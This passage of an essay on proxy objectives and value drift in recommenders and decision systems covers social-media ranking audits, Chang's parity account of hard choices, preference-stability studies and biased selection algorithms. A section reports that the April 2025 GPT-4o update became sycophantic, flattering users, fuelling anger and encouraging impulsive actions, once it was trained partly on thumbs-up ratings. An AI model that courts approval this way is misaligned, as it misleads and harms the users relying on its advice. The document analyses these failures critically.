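| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that cares about future visits loses almost nothing, because the trial is short for most users and the platform offers a popular item throughout. It never measures utility, but it needs to know roughly how benefits vary among users.

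The large average gain partly reflects the model's assumptions. In the model, fans enjoy niche items more the rarer they are, so a few people with very large benefits account for nearly all of the improvement. In simulations, Besbes and colleagues tried other distributions of benefit and a platform that didn't know the distribution. Engagement and utility still diverged when few users liked niche items, and a trial period still helped.

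The paper leaves changing preferences for later work. This gap matters for value drift because the platform stops testing a user's preferences once it has switched her to popular items. If she comes to love jazz five years later, the platform will never detect the change.

### Evidence from social media

Kristina Lerman's term "functional misalignment" covers many of these failures. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, she defines it as a systematic mismatch between what algorithms optimise (accurate prediction of observable behaviour) and the human goals the predictions should serve. It is "functional" because the systems work as their designers intended.

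Lerman also expects the mismatch to tend to favour quick emotional reactions over considered judgments. Quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent from person to person, which makes them easier for systems to learn to predict. She argues that feedback loops and the interaction of millions of users then amplify the effect. Her paper draws on earlier research and presents no new data, but several studies of Twitter, now X, are relevant to her argument.

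Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

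In the preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), the tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) than the most recent tweets did. They made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm's choices, but also more happiness.

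Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the tweets the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's politics. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

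These audits show that engagement and stated wishes differ, but a wish to see a tweet is only indirect evidence of a person's values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured values more directly. They asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence of thought, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then correlated each user's ranking of the values with several features of the feed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 the reverse order.

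Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

How well engagement reflects people's values seems to depend on the type of engagement. For likes and reposts, the correlation with users' values was between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the party and the action. For replies, it was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest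 that arguing with a post may therefore bring the user more posts like it. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, part of the problem lies in the weights, which a platform could change without giving up behavioural data.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines the same conflict in Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants scrolled through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts for one minute, interacting as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but hadn't engaged with such sources significantly more.

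Twenty participants then designed a feed for an imaginary person from 15 posts. On average, their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking did, which is some evidence against the worry that people will ask only for views they share. Four participants produced feeds close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would, and the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable.

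The study can't show how common the conflict is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had shown it. The criterion for inclusion was also easy to meet. Participants qualified if they engaged with a low-quality post and later gave that type of content no more than one coin, but splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each only 1.25. People may also apply higher standards when choosing a feed for somebody else than when browsing their own.

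### Approval as a target: the GPT-4o update

If clicks are too impulsive, a designer might ask people whether a recommendation was good. Those judgments can mislead too, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

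OpenAI published an explanation in early May. The company trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce higher-scoring answers. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful in itself, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

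The model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release it.

This is the company's own account, and the update also included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data, so the account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the buttons. They could have contributed, because someone who asks whether to leave a job can give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up within seconds but won't know for months whether it was good advice.

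### Can any proxy stand in for a value?

Engineers can try to repair each of these faults by changing a weight, running a trial or adding a test for flattery. Chang thinks such repairs will fail in the long run. In a talk that the Institute for Ethics in AI wrote up, she rejects the assumption that designers can always achieve an evaluative end by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances. She calls this assumption "values proxy".

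Chang gives the example of an algorithm that looks for CVs resembling those of a firm's current staff. It may mark down good applicants only because they belong to different demographic groups. She wants designers to build "value-based" AI that mostly avoids such proxies and processes evaluative facts directly. She adds that these systems would have to be small, and that each should deal with a distinct kind of normative problem instead of a particular practical task.

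A value can look very different from case to case. Being helpful can mean giving one caller a quick answer and talking another out of a purchase. A list of observable features that fits every past case of helpfulness may therefore not fit the next one.

However, most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ in value without also differing in some descriptive way. If that is right, some description matches helpfulness in every case, though it may be too complicated for anyone to write down or for a machine to learn. Chang's claim is therefore more plausible about the proxies designers can use than about every possible proxy. How well a usable proxy can match helpfulness is partly an empirical question.

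Chang's alternative also has a difficulty, because a machine can work only with recorded inputs. To take account of an applicant's kindness, it needs a record of it, such as a reference from a former manager, who may have exaggerated or meant something else by "kind". Human judgments become proxies once they are recorded. If Chang counts a recorded judgment as non-evaluative, her objection applies to anything a value-based system could learn from. If she counts it as evaluative, then the thumbs-up in ChatGPT was evaluative too, and evaluative content does not make a proxy safe to optimise.

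Chang could reply that what matters is how the machine uses the record. A doctor uses a thermometer to learn about a patient's health, but a normal reading isn't her goal, and she ignores the reading if the patient has just drunk hot tea. A machine that used references this way would be less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than one that looked for the largest number of kind words. But to train it, engineers would still need a measurable sign that it was weighing the evidence well, and that sign would be a proxy too.

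Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem only partly supports Chang. It shows how badly a fixed, incomplete proxy can fail, but it applies equally to evaluative and non-evaluative attributes. A machine that rewarded honesty and left out kindness could fail in the same way as one that rewarded clicks. Their result about changing the proxy also suggests that a series of imperfect proxies might succeed where any single one would fail.

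Some narrow proxies work well. A route planner that ranks roads by predicted travel time gives most commuters what they want, and in Kleinberg's model longer sessions are a good sign if the only change is that content holds the reflective side's interest for longer. But a proxy can fail even on a narrow task, as the use of health-care costs to represent medical need shows. The successes don't refute Chang, who denies only that such proxies work across a wide range of circumstances.

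That range includes changes over time. When the hiring firm changed its standard, the number of calls a worker closed became a poor proxy, even though it still measured the same thing.

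## When neither option is better: hard choices and forced rankings

Chang's criticism of forced rankings depends on some options really being on a par. The usual argument that such options exist is based on what happens when one of two options gets slightly better.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Maya is leaving school and asks a careers app whether to go into law (A) or graphic design (B). She has spent a month in each kind of office and knows the pay and the hours. Law pays better, design suits her talents better, and after much thought she judges neither career better than the other.

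A and B may not be equally good for Maya, even if neither is better. Suppose a law firm offers her £500 a year more than she expected, and call this option A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. But Maya may find that the extra £500 doesn't help her choose.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out this argument, which he takes from Chang, in five steps. With Maya's careers, they are:

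1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. A and B are not equally good, because if they were, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

No single score can represent these judgments. Suppose the app gives better careers higher scores. Neither A nor B is better than the other, so neither can score higher, and their scores must be equal, perhaps 70. A+ is better than A, so it must score higher, perhaps 70.1. But then A+ also scores higher than B, which contradicts the third step. More data or more decimal places would not help, because the contradiction arises whichever three numbers the app uses.

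A large enough raise would decide the choice, so the argument applies only to options that are fairly close overall. But the choice doesn't have to be important. Goodman points out that marrying someone you love is a big decision but not necessarily a hard one, while choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia can be hard even though little depends on it.

### Parity and commitment

Chang explains this by saying that A and B are on a par. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes such options as different in kind but "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". No common unit measures both, but people often compare things without one. For example, few people would struggle to choose between falling in love and watching television, though nobody can say how many times better falling in love is.

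Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. A+ is on a par with B, and B with A, but A+ is better than A. A ranked list must put A+ above A, and wherever the app puts B, the list will wrongly show it as better or worse than at least one of the other two.

If Maya's options are on a par, she can't settle the choice by thinking harder about pay and talent. Chang holds that she can still choose for a reason, because she can commit herself. As Goodman explains the view, Maya's "given" reasons are facts that hold whatever she wills, such as the salary. When these leave the options on a par, she can put her will behind a feature of design, perhaps the chance to make things. This gives her a new, "will-based" reason to choose design, and makes it the better career for her.

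On Chang's account, willing can create reasons only when the given reasons are on a par. Maya therefore could not make a plainly worse career better by committing to it, which addresses the objection that people could justify anything by wanting it enough. The account depends on such cases existing, and a critic who rejects parity has no need of will-based reasons.

Maya could also choose law just because her cousin is a lawyer and the forms are on the kitchen table, without committing to anything. Chang calls this "drifting". It is different from value drift, since a person can drift into a career while her values and the app's recommendations stay the same.

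Commitment, on the other hand, can cause value drift. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang argued in her talk that what people do in hard choices shapes their later values. If Maya commits herself to making things, the app will be working from last year's outdated record of what she wanted until new data arrives.

Chang also argued that a machine can predict how someone would commit but cannot commit for them. Suppose the app correctly predicts that Maya would commit to design, and enrols her on a course. She ends up in the career she would have chosen, but she has not committed to it herself, so on Chang's view design is still only on a par with law. In her interview with Cherwell, Chang compared this to following well-meaning parents in everything. The parents' choices need not be bad, but the person becomes what the parents wanted. The harm in an accurate prediction is easier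 to see if part of the value of a career lies in having chosen it than if all that matters is where Maya ends up.

### Rival readings

The small-improvement argument does not prove that parity exists. Other philosophers accept that people make judgments like Maya's and explain them differently.

On one reading, Maya is uncertain whether one career is better for her or the two are equal. A raise of £500 doesn't settle the choice because it is small compared with everything she doesn't know. If so, a recommender could help by finding out more about her and the jobs. Chang replies with cases where the person knows everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and cares only about which is tastier to her, may find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change that. The example works only if people know their own tastes well. A defender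 of the uncertainty reading can say that they don't, and that pleasure is hard to measure even for the person who feels it.

The philosopher John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may likewise be indeterminate whether law is better for Maya than design. To make "better" precise, she would have to fix exactly how much pay counts against talent. Law is better on some acceptable weightings, and design is better on others. A+ is better than A on all of them but better than B only on some. This reading blocks the argument at its first step, because the claim that A is neither better nor worse than B is indeterminate rather than true.

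In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that if a choice is uncertain or indeterminate, or if the options cannot be compared, nothing in the options themselves forbids flipping a coin, but that in a hard choice this is never permissible on the basis of the options alone. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang could answer that the coin is acceptable there because deliberating would waste time, a reason outside the options. But then her test is hard to apply, since almost any real choice takes time.

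Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that two options cannot be compared in value if neither is better and a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. On his view, either choice is then reasonable, and the person simply picks one. Chang objects that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which would make no sense if the options were incomparable.

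She also imagines a law job so badly paid that design is clearly better, then raises the pay by £100 at a time until the job is A. It seems implausible that one such step could make two comparable jobs incomparable. Critics reply that similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

Keeping the score and adding a fixed margin for near ties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one career counts as better only if it leads by at least 3 points, and A and B score 70 while A+ scores 70.1. A+ then correctly no longer beats B, but it also no longer beats A, even though A+ is the same job as A with more pay. To get both comparisons right, the margin has to be wide between careers that differ in kind and close to zero between versions of the same career. The app would need information about each pair that the two scores don't contain.

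A bare ranking of A over B is too strong whichever reading is correct. On the uncertainty reading, it leaves out the doubt about which option is better, and on the other readings, there is no fact that A is better. The dispute matters more for what the app should do next. It should gather evidence if Maya is merely uncertain, but if Chang is right, it should return the choice to her however much evidence it has.

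### When the same person answers differently

Recommenders usually learn from answers that people give once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give the same answers again. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

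Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the second, larger study, each of the six appeared twice per session. The researchers expected participants to agree almost unanimously on three of these pairs and to disagree on the other three. In one of the controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

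For each participant and pair, Boerstler and colleagues counted how often the answer differed from the one that participant gave most often. This happened in about 1% of cases or fewer for the uncontroversial pairs. For the controversial pairs, they report an average of around 10–18% across the two studies, although their results for the pairs that actually divided participants come to about 10–14%. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study's analysis were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

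These changes could be noise from slips and moods rather than changes in a participant's values. Carelessness alone is a poor explanation, since it would also have affected the easy pairs. Participants also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual ones. The number of features to compare doesn't explain much either. One uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, and answers to it were 99% stable.

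A better version of the noise explanation is that small disturbances change an answer only when the decision is close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores (the correlation between stability and the difference in score was 0.43). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights came from the participants' own answers. If someone wavered over a pair, the two patients would tend to get similar scores whatever caused the wavering.

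The answers might also reflect real changes of mind. Two weeks is a short time for values to change, but answering up to 600 questions about who should get a kidney could lead someone to reconsider. A change of mind would usually show up as a run of one answer followed by a run of the other, whereas noise would scatter the exceptions. The stability measure does not distinguish between these patterns. A participant who switched once after the eighth of ten sessions and one who made two unrelated slips would both be 80% stable.

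Finally, the choices may have been hard in Chang's sense. If two patients are on a par, a participant can choose one on one day and the other on another without making a mistake either time. Most participants were not choosing at random, however. Someone who flipped a coin for all 20 appearances of a pair would give their less frequent answer about 41% of the time, far more often than the participants did. The participants may have had a clear preference, or they may have committed to a principle early on and kept to it.

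Researchers could give one patient an extra year of life and see whether participants then consistently chose her. But a participant whose choices are noisy might go from choosing her 50% of the time to 55%, and one who found the patients on a par might change just as little. Wang argues that behaviour alone cannot separate hard choices from ties or uncertainty, because the difference lies in how people understand the options, so researchers would have to ask participants about that too.

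Whatever the cause, unstable answers make value drift difficult to measure. If someone gives her usual answer 87% of the time and each answer is independent, her answers to two surveys will differ about 23% of the time even if her values never change. An engineer who compared only those two surveys could easily mistake the difference for a change in values.

The problem extends to models built from the answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions. Models from two sessions with a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed on 89%, so roughly half of the disagreement within real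 people came from fitting models to so few answers. Even so, a tool trained on a doctor's answers from one afternoon could differ noticeably from one trained on the same doctor's answers a week later.

### What forced comparisons leave out

Boerstler and colleagues required participants to choose a patient every time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) use a mathematical model to examine what researchers cannot learn from such questions. They assume that a person has several weighted priorities for how a decision rule should work, such as saving the most lives or spreading harm fairly.

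Some priorities apply to a pattern of decisions and don't settle any single one. In an example based on one of theirs, a trustee must award two equal grants, one in spring and one in autumn, each to either Ana or Ben. Ana is the trustee's cousin. The trustee gives 90% of the weight to equality, so that each person gets something, and 10% to helping family. A researcher asks who should get the spring grant without saying who will get the autumn one. Equality favours Ana if Ben gets the autumn grant, and Ben if Ana does. These possibilities cancel out, so the family tie decides and the trustee says "Ana". The trustee gives the same answer about autumn, so the two answers together would give Ana both grants.

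A system that learns from these answers gives both grants to Ana. By the trustee's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.10 and one grant each is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when the considerations cancel exactly, no number of such questions can reveal the weight of the missing priority. The loss can be severe even when they cancel only partly. In one of their examples, someone wants to divide goods almost equally, with slightly more for one recipient, and the system infers that this recipient should get everything.

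A hiring firm can lose information in the same way. A manager who wants a team with varied backgrounds can't express that preference by choosing between two applicants unless she knows who else is joining. Here the problem is that the question leaves out the rest of the team, and it would remain even if no choice were hard.

The second failure concerns conflict within a single case. Most preference-learning systems give each option one score and treat hesitation as random noise around the difference. Flanigan and Si instead keep two totals, s⁺ for the weighted evidence in favour of the first option and s⁻ for the evidence in favour of the second. If both are very small, the person is indifferent, as she might be about whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If s⁺ + s⁻ is large enough to matter, she is in conflict when

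|s⁺ − s⁻| < τ(s⁺ + s⁻)

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers could meet this condition, because the evidence is strong on both sides.

This model can reproduce Maya's judgments, which a fixed margin could not, because it uses two numbers for each pair of options. Suppose law scores 8 for pay and 4 for interest, design scores 4 and 8, and Maya gives pay and interest a weight of one half each. Law leads by 4 on pay and trails by 4 on interest, so the weighted total in favour of each is 2. If A+ raises the pay score to 8.2, the totals become 2.1 and 2. With τ = 0.25, she is in conflict if the totals differ by less than 1.025, and they differ by 0.1. When she compares A+ with A, all the evidence favours A+, so it wins if £500 is enough to matter to her.

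People seem to experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si re-examined 20 interviews from another study of kidney decisions and found signs of indecision in 18 of them, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

They then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose anyway. Each simulated person weighed five features of possible recipients. When undecided, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and others favoured the recipient most like themselves. The system treated every answer as a firm preference, apart from ordinary noise, and its estimates of the weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

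The resulting decisions were still good on average. The system lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake in a typical case, with the largest loss when people favoured recipients like themselves. In the worst possible case, though, the loss was between 17% and 39% of the largest amount that could be at stake. Such a tool might perform well when tested on ordinary cases and then make a serious mistake about an unusual patient.

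Letting people say "I can't decide" avoids this distortion and gives the system more information. In Maya's case, suppose the weight she gives to pay is unknown. If she has to choose and picks law, the system can infer that the weight is probably above 0.5. If she is allowed to say she can't decide, and does, the model above places the weight between 0.375 and 0.625, a much narrower range.

At a moderate level of indecision, with thresholds of 0.4, a system that used these reports brought its error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100, on a scale where the maximum is 2. A system that forced a choice had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as it assumed. One that discarded the undecided answers did worse, at 0.34. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no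 difference. This partly answers Wang's doubt that ordinary respondents could reliably tell a hard choice from a tie, since saying they are undecided may be enough for a system to learn the weights.

These results come from simulations in which people reported their indecision accurately and the system picked the most informative questions. Real people might say "I can't decide" to save effort. Flanigan and Si also measure success by how closely the system recovers a set of exact weights. If Chang is right, there may be no exact weights to recover until the person commits. A system that reports weights of one half for pay and one half for interest would then again be giving Maya's values a precision they lack.

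### The Parity Model

Chang is trying to turn her view into a method for designing software. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes the project, which she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes. A British government-funded research grant supports the work. Recruitment is one of its main applications, and the hiring tool from earlier can illustrate the method's steps.

The firm first gives the tool evaluative criteria, such as patience and product knowledge, instead of the kind of proxy Chang distrusts. The tool compares applicants by these criteria and ranks one above another when one is better. When it compares the blunt support worker with the patient former nurse, it classifies the choice as hard and flags the pair instead of scoring them.

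The flag brings in the hiring committee, which considers what matters most for this post and commits itself. It might decide that this team will stand for patience, and hire the nurse. The firm then updates the algorithm to reflect the commitment, so the committee influences later rankings as well as the present decision.

A law that required a person to review automated decisions would also bring in the committee, but the law alone wouldn't identify the hard cases. The tool would need a way to do that. It can't rely on close scores, because two applicants may have similar scores either when they are equally good or when the tool has too little information about them.

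Listing every option that no other option beats in all respects doesn't work either. Wang points out that the list would include both a piece of cake and the prevention of the Holocaust, because the cake is better in one respect, even though nobody finds it hard to choose between them.

Wang suggests using several scoring models, each with a different but acceptable set of weights, and flagging a choice when they disagree. In Maya's case, a model that gives pay a weight of 0.4 scores law at 5.6 and design at 6.4. A weight of 0.6 reverses the scores, so the app flags the choice. With the raise, law scores 5.68 and 6.52. The models still disagree about law and design, but both rank law with the raise (A+) above law without it (A), so the method passes the small-improvement test. Wang offers it as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it.

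Someone has to decide what range of weights is acceptable. The tool will flag almost nothing if the range is too narrow and nearly everything if it is too wide. Among 400 applicants there are 79,800 pairs, so if even 5% of them were hard choices, the committee would face about 4,000 flags. The firm would probably flag only the choices that affected who reached the shortlist.

The committee committed to patience for one post, in a choice between two people. If the firm updates the tool to treat this as a general rule, the tool will rank patient beginners above blunt experts next year without anyone's input, and the past commitment will become another source of lag. The firm could instead keep the commitment on file with its date and purpose, and ask the committee whether to renew it for each new post.

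Little of this exists yet. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a one-year project with simplified "toy" models. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to help people with personal choices. The user describes a choice, and the app judges whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and invites the user to consider possible commitments. The faculty reports no test results, but its account is undated, so the team may have made progress since.

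### Should machines make hard choices at all?

Goodman accepts Chang's account of parity and draws from it the more restrictive conclusion that AI cannot, and should not, resolve hard choices. He argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces a complex problem to a single number. If human values cannot always be represented that way, then learning a person's objective function by watching her behave, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes, cannot guarantee that a machine's objective matches her values.

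Goodman applies this to algorithmic fairness. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a fair algorithm, and he thinks that some of them are on a par and that only people, as moral agents, can commit to one. Engineers can then build that definition into a system, so the limit on machines applies to choosing a definition, not to using it. Goodman expects people to delegate many other decisions to machines, and he thinks this is right.

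Chang (2021) had set out a similar position as a fallback in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, writing that designers should ideally build AI that respects parity, but that if they can't, it should not make any of our decisions. Goodman's position is less restrictive than this fallback, but he sees no obvious way to tell in advance when a person will face a hard choice, which casts doubt on the flag that the Parity Model relies on. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, the two are nonetheless collaborating on an early-stage project, led by Goodman and also including Russell, to develop algorithms that recognise hard choices for senior military commanders.

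Goodman's argument shows that a single score for each option cannot represent parity, but a machine might still be able to detect it. Engineers could train a tool to predict whether a committee would find a choice hard. The training would minimise a single number, the rate of wrong predictions, but that number would rank versions of the tool rather than applicants. Whether such predictions could be accurate is an empirical question, and the training data would have to come from people who had thought carefully about the difference between a hard choice and a tie.

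Wang agrees that present systems cannot recognise hard choices but raises four objections to Goodman and Chang's argument. They don't say which kind of AI they mean and hardly discuss advanced language models. They don't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices, when nobody demanded this of older software. They apply a theory about beings who respond to reasons to systems that may not. They also make no constructive proposal.

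The last objection has less force against Chang now that the Parity Model exists in outline. The second is more serious, because a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by weighted marks also ignores parity. Wang answers that this fault matters more in systems with wider uses and less supervision. A recruiter can see the weights in a spreadsheet and may well question them, but a trained model can give her a score of 0.71 without any weights or reasons she could question.

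Wang grants that a chatbot can discuss both sides of Maya's choice and call it hard. But it would be predicting what people tend to write about such choices, and Wang knows of no study showing that language models can distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty. A good prediction might still be useful to someone who wants advice, since it could prompt her to think about what she wants to stand for.

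Wang also doubts that a person can always be involved. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice about risk to a person would defeat its own purpose and could cause accidents. The alternatives are to let the machine pick arbitrarily, which is quick, uses few resources and is perhaps fairer, or to let it resolve the choice as people do when they deliberate, by revising its own objectives. Wang knows of no technology that would let a machine do this, and warns that a machine able to change its objectives might pursue harmful ones.

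A careers app doesn't need that ability. Maya has months to decide, and the app can show her both careers unranked, tell her that the extra £500 doesn't settle the matter, and leave the commitment to her.

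## From recommendation to decision in hiring, admissions, health care and courts

Maya can take months to choose. A recruiter with 400 applications, or a judge with a few minutes for each case, has to act sooner and may rely on a score. Turning a score into a decision involves further choices, and those choices can be wrong even if the system's predictions are accurate.

### Thresholds, defaults and overrides

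After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge sets the conditions for release before trial. From March 2011 to June 2013, court staff informed this decision with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal record. The answers produced a score from 0 to 24, used to predict misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high.

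Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, sorts decision systems by how much they rely on an algorithm. At one end people decide without an algorithm, and at the other a rule fixes the outcome. In between, people see a prediction, either alone or with an explicit recommendation. Kentucky's judges saw only predictions until June 2011, when a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

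The points did not determine where that threshold should be. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously waived money bail in only 32%. To match judges' earlier practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency for totals below 4 instead of below 14. Either threshold is compatible with the same predictions, so the choice depends on how people weigh a defendant's freedom against the risk of misconduct. If legislators later weighed these differently but did not change the threshold, the recommendations would drift from the legislators' values even if every prediction was as accurate as before.

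Kentucky's threshold affected how many people had to pay for their release. In other systems, the number of people selected is fixed. The hiring firm has three jobs to fill whatever the scores are, so its threshold only affects who gets considered. A recruiter who reads the first twenty applications never sees the twenty-first, even if it scored only 0.001 lower than the twentieth and the choice between them would have been hard.

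A system also needs a default outcome for when nobody intervenes, and it may let someone override it. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, but a few words to a court officer by phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

### Programs that copied earlier selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to choose which applicants to interview. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote it to save work, and the school hoped it would also make selection more consistent. He studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

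The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that this bias may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year.

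Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew had not reported the bias.

Both the record and the target were at fault. The school wanted good medical students, but Franglen designed his program to reproduce the panel's gradings. As Lowry and Macpherson stress, the program reflected a bias that already existed. Its high correlation with the panel's gradings looked like a sign of quality but also measured how closely it had copied the panel's prejudice, so further comparisons with the panel could not have exposed the problem.

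British law had prohibited sex discrimination in education since 1975 and racial discrimination since 1976, so the program conflicted with the law from the start. The program could also have produced drift, because it would have kept applying the selectors' old standards if they had become fairer after 1979. But there is no record of how the selectors' views changed, so nobody can say whether the gap between their standards and the program's grew.

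Amazon's experimental hiring tool had a similar fault, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

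By 2015 Amazon had realised the tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but the sources said they might still discriminate in other ways.

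Dastin does not say exactly what the models were trained to predict, and whether a mostly male record leads a model to score women lower depends on that target. If the target was good job performance, and the women in the record had performed as well as the men, the word "women's" should not have lowered a score. The word would have lowered scores if the target was resemblance to the people Amazon usually dealt with, which seems closer to what the sources describe.

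Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random, so Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is therefore unknown how many applicants the tool harmed, if any.

### Predicting cost in place of need

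Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who most need one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

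The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th percentile.

The score was nearly unbiased as a prediction of cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same scores.

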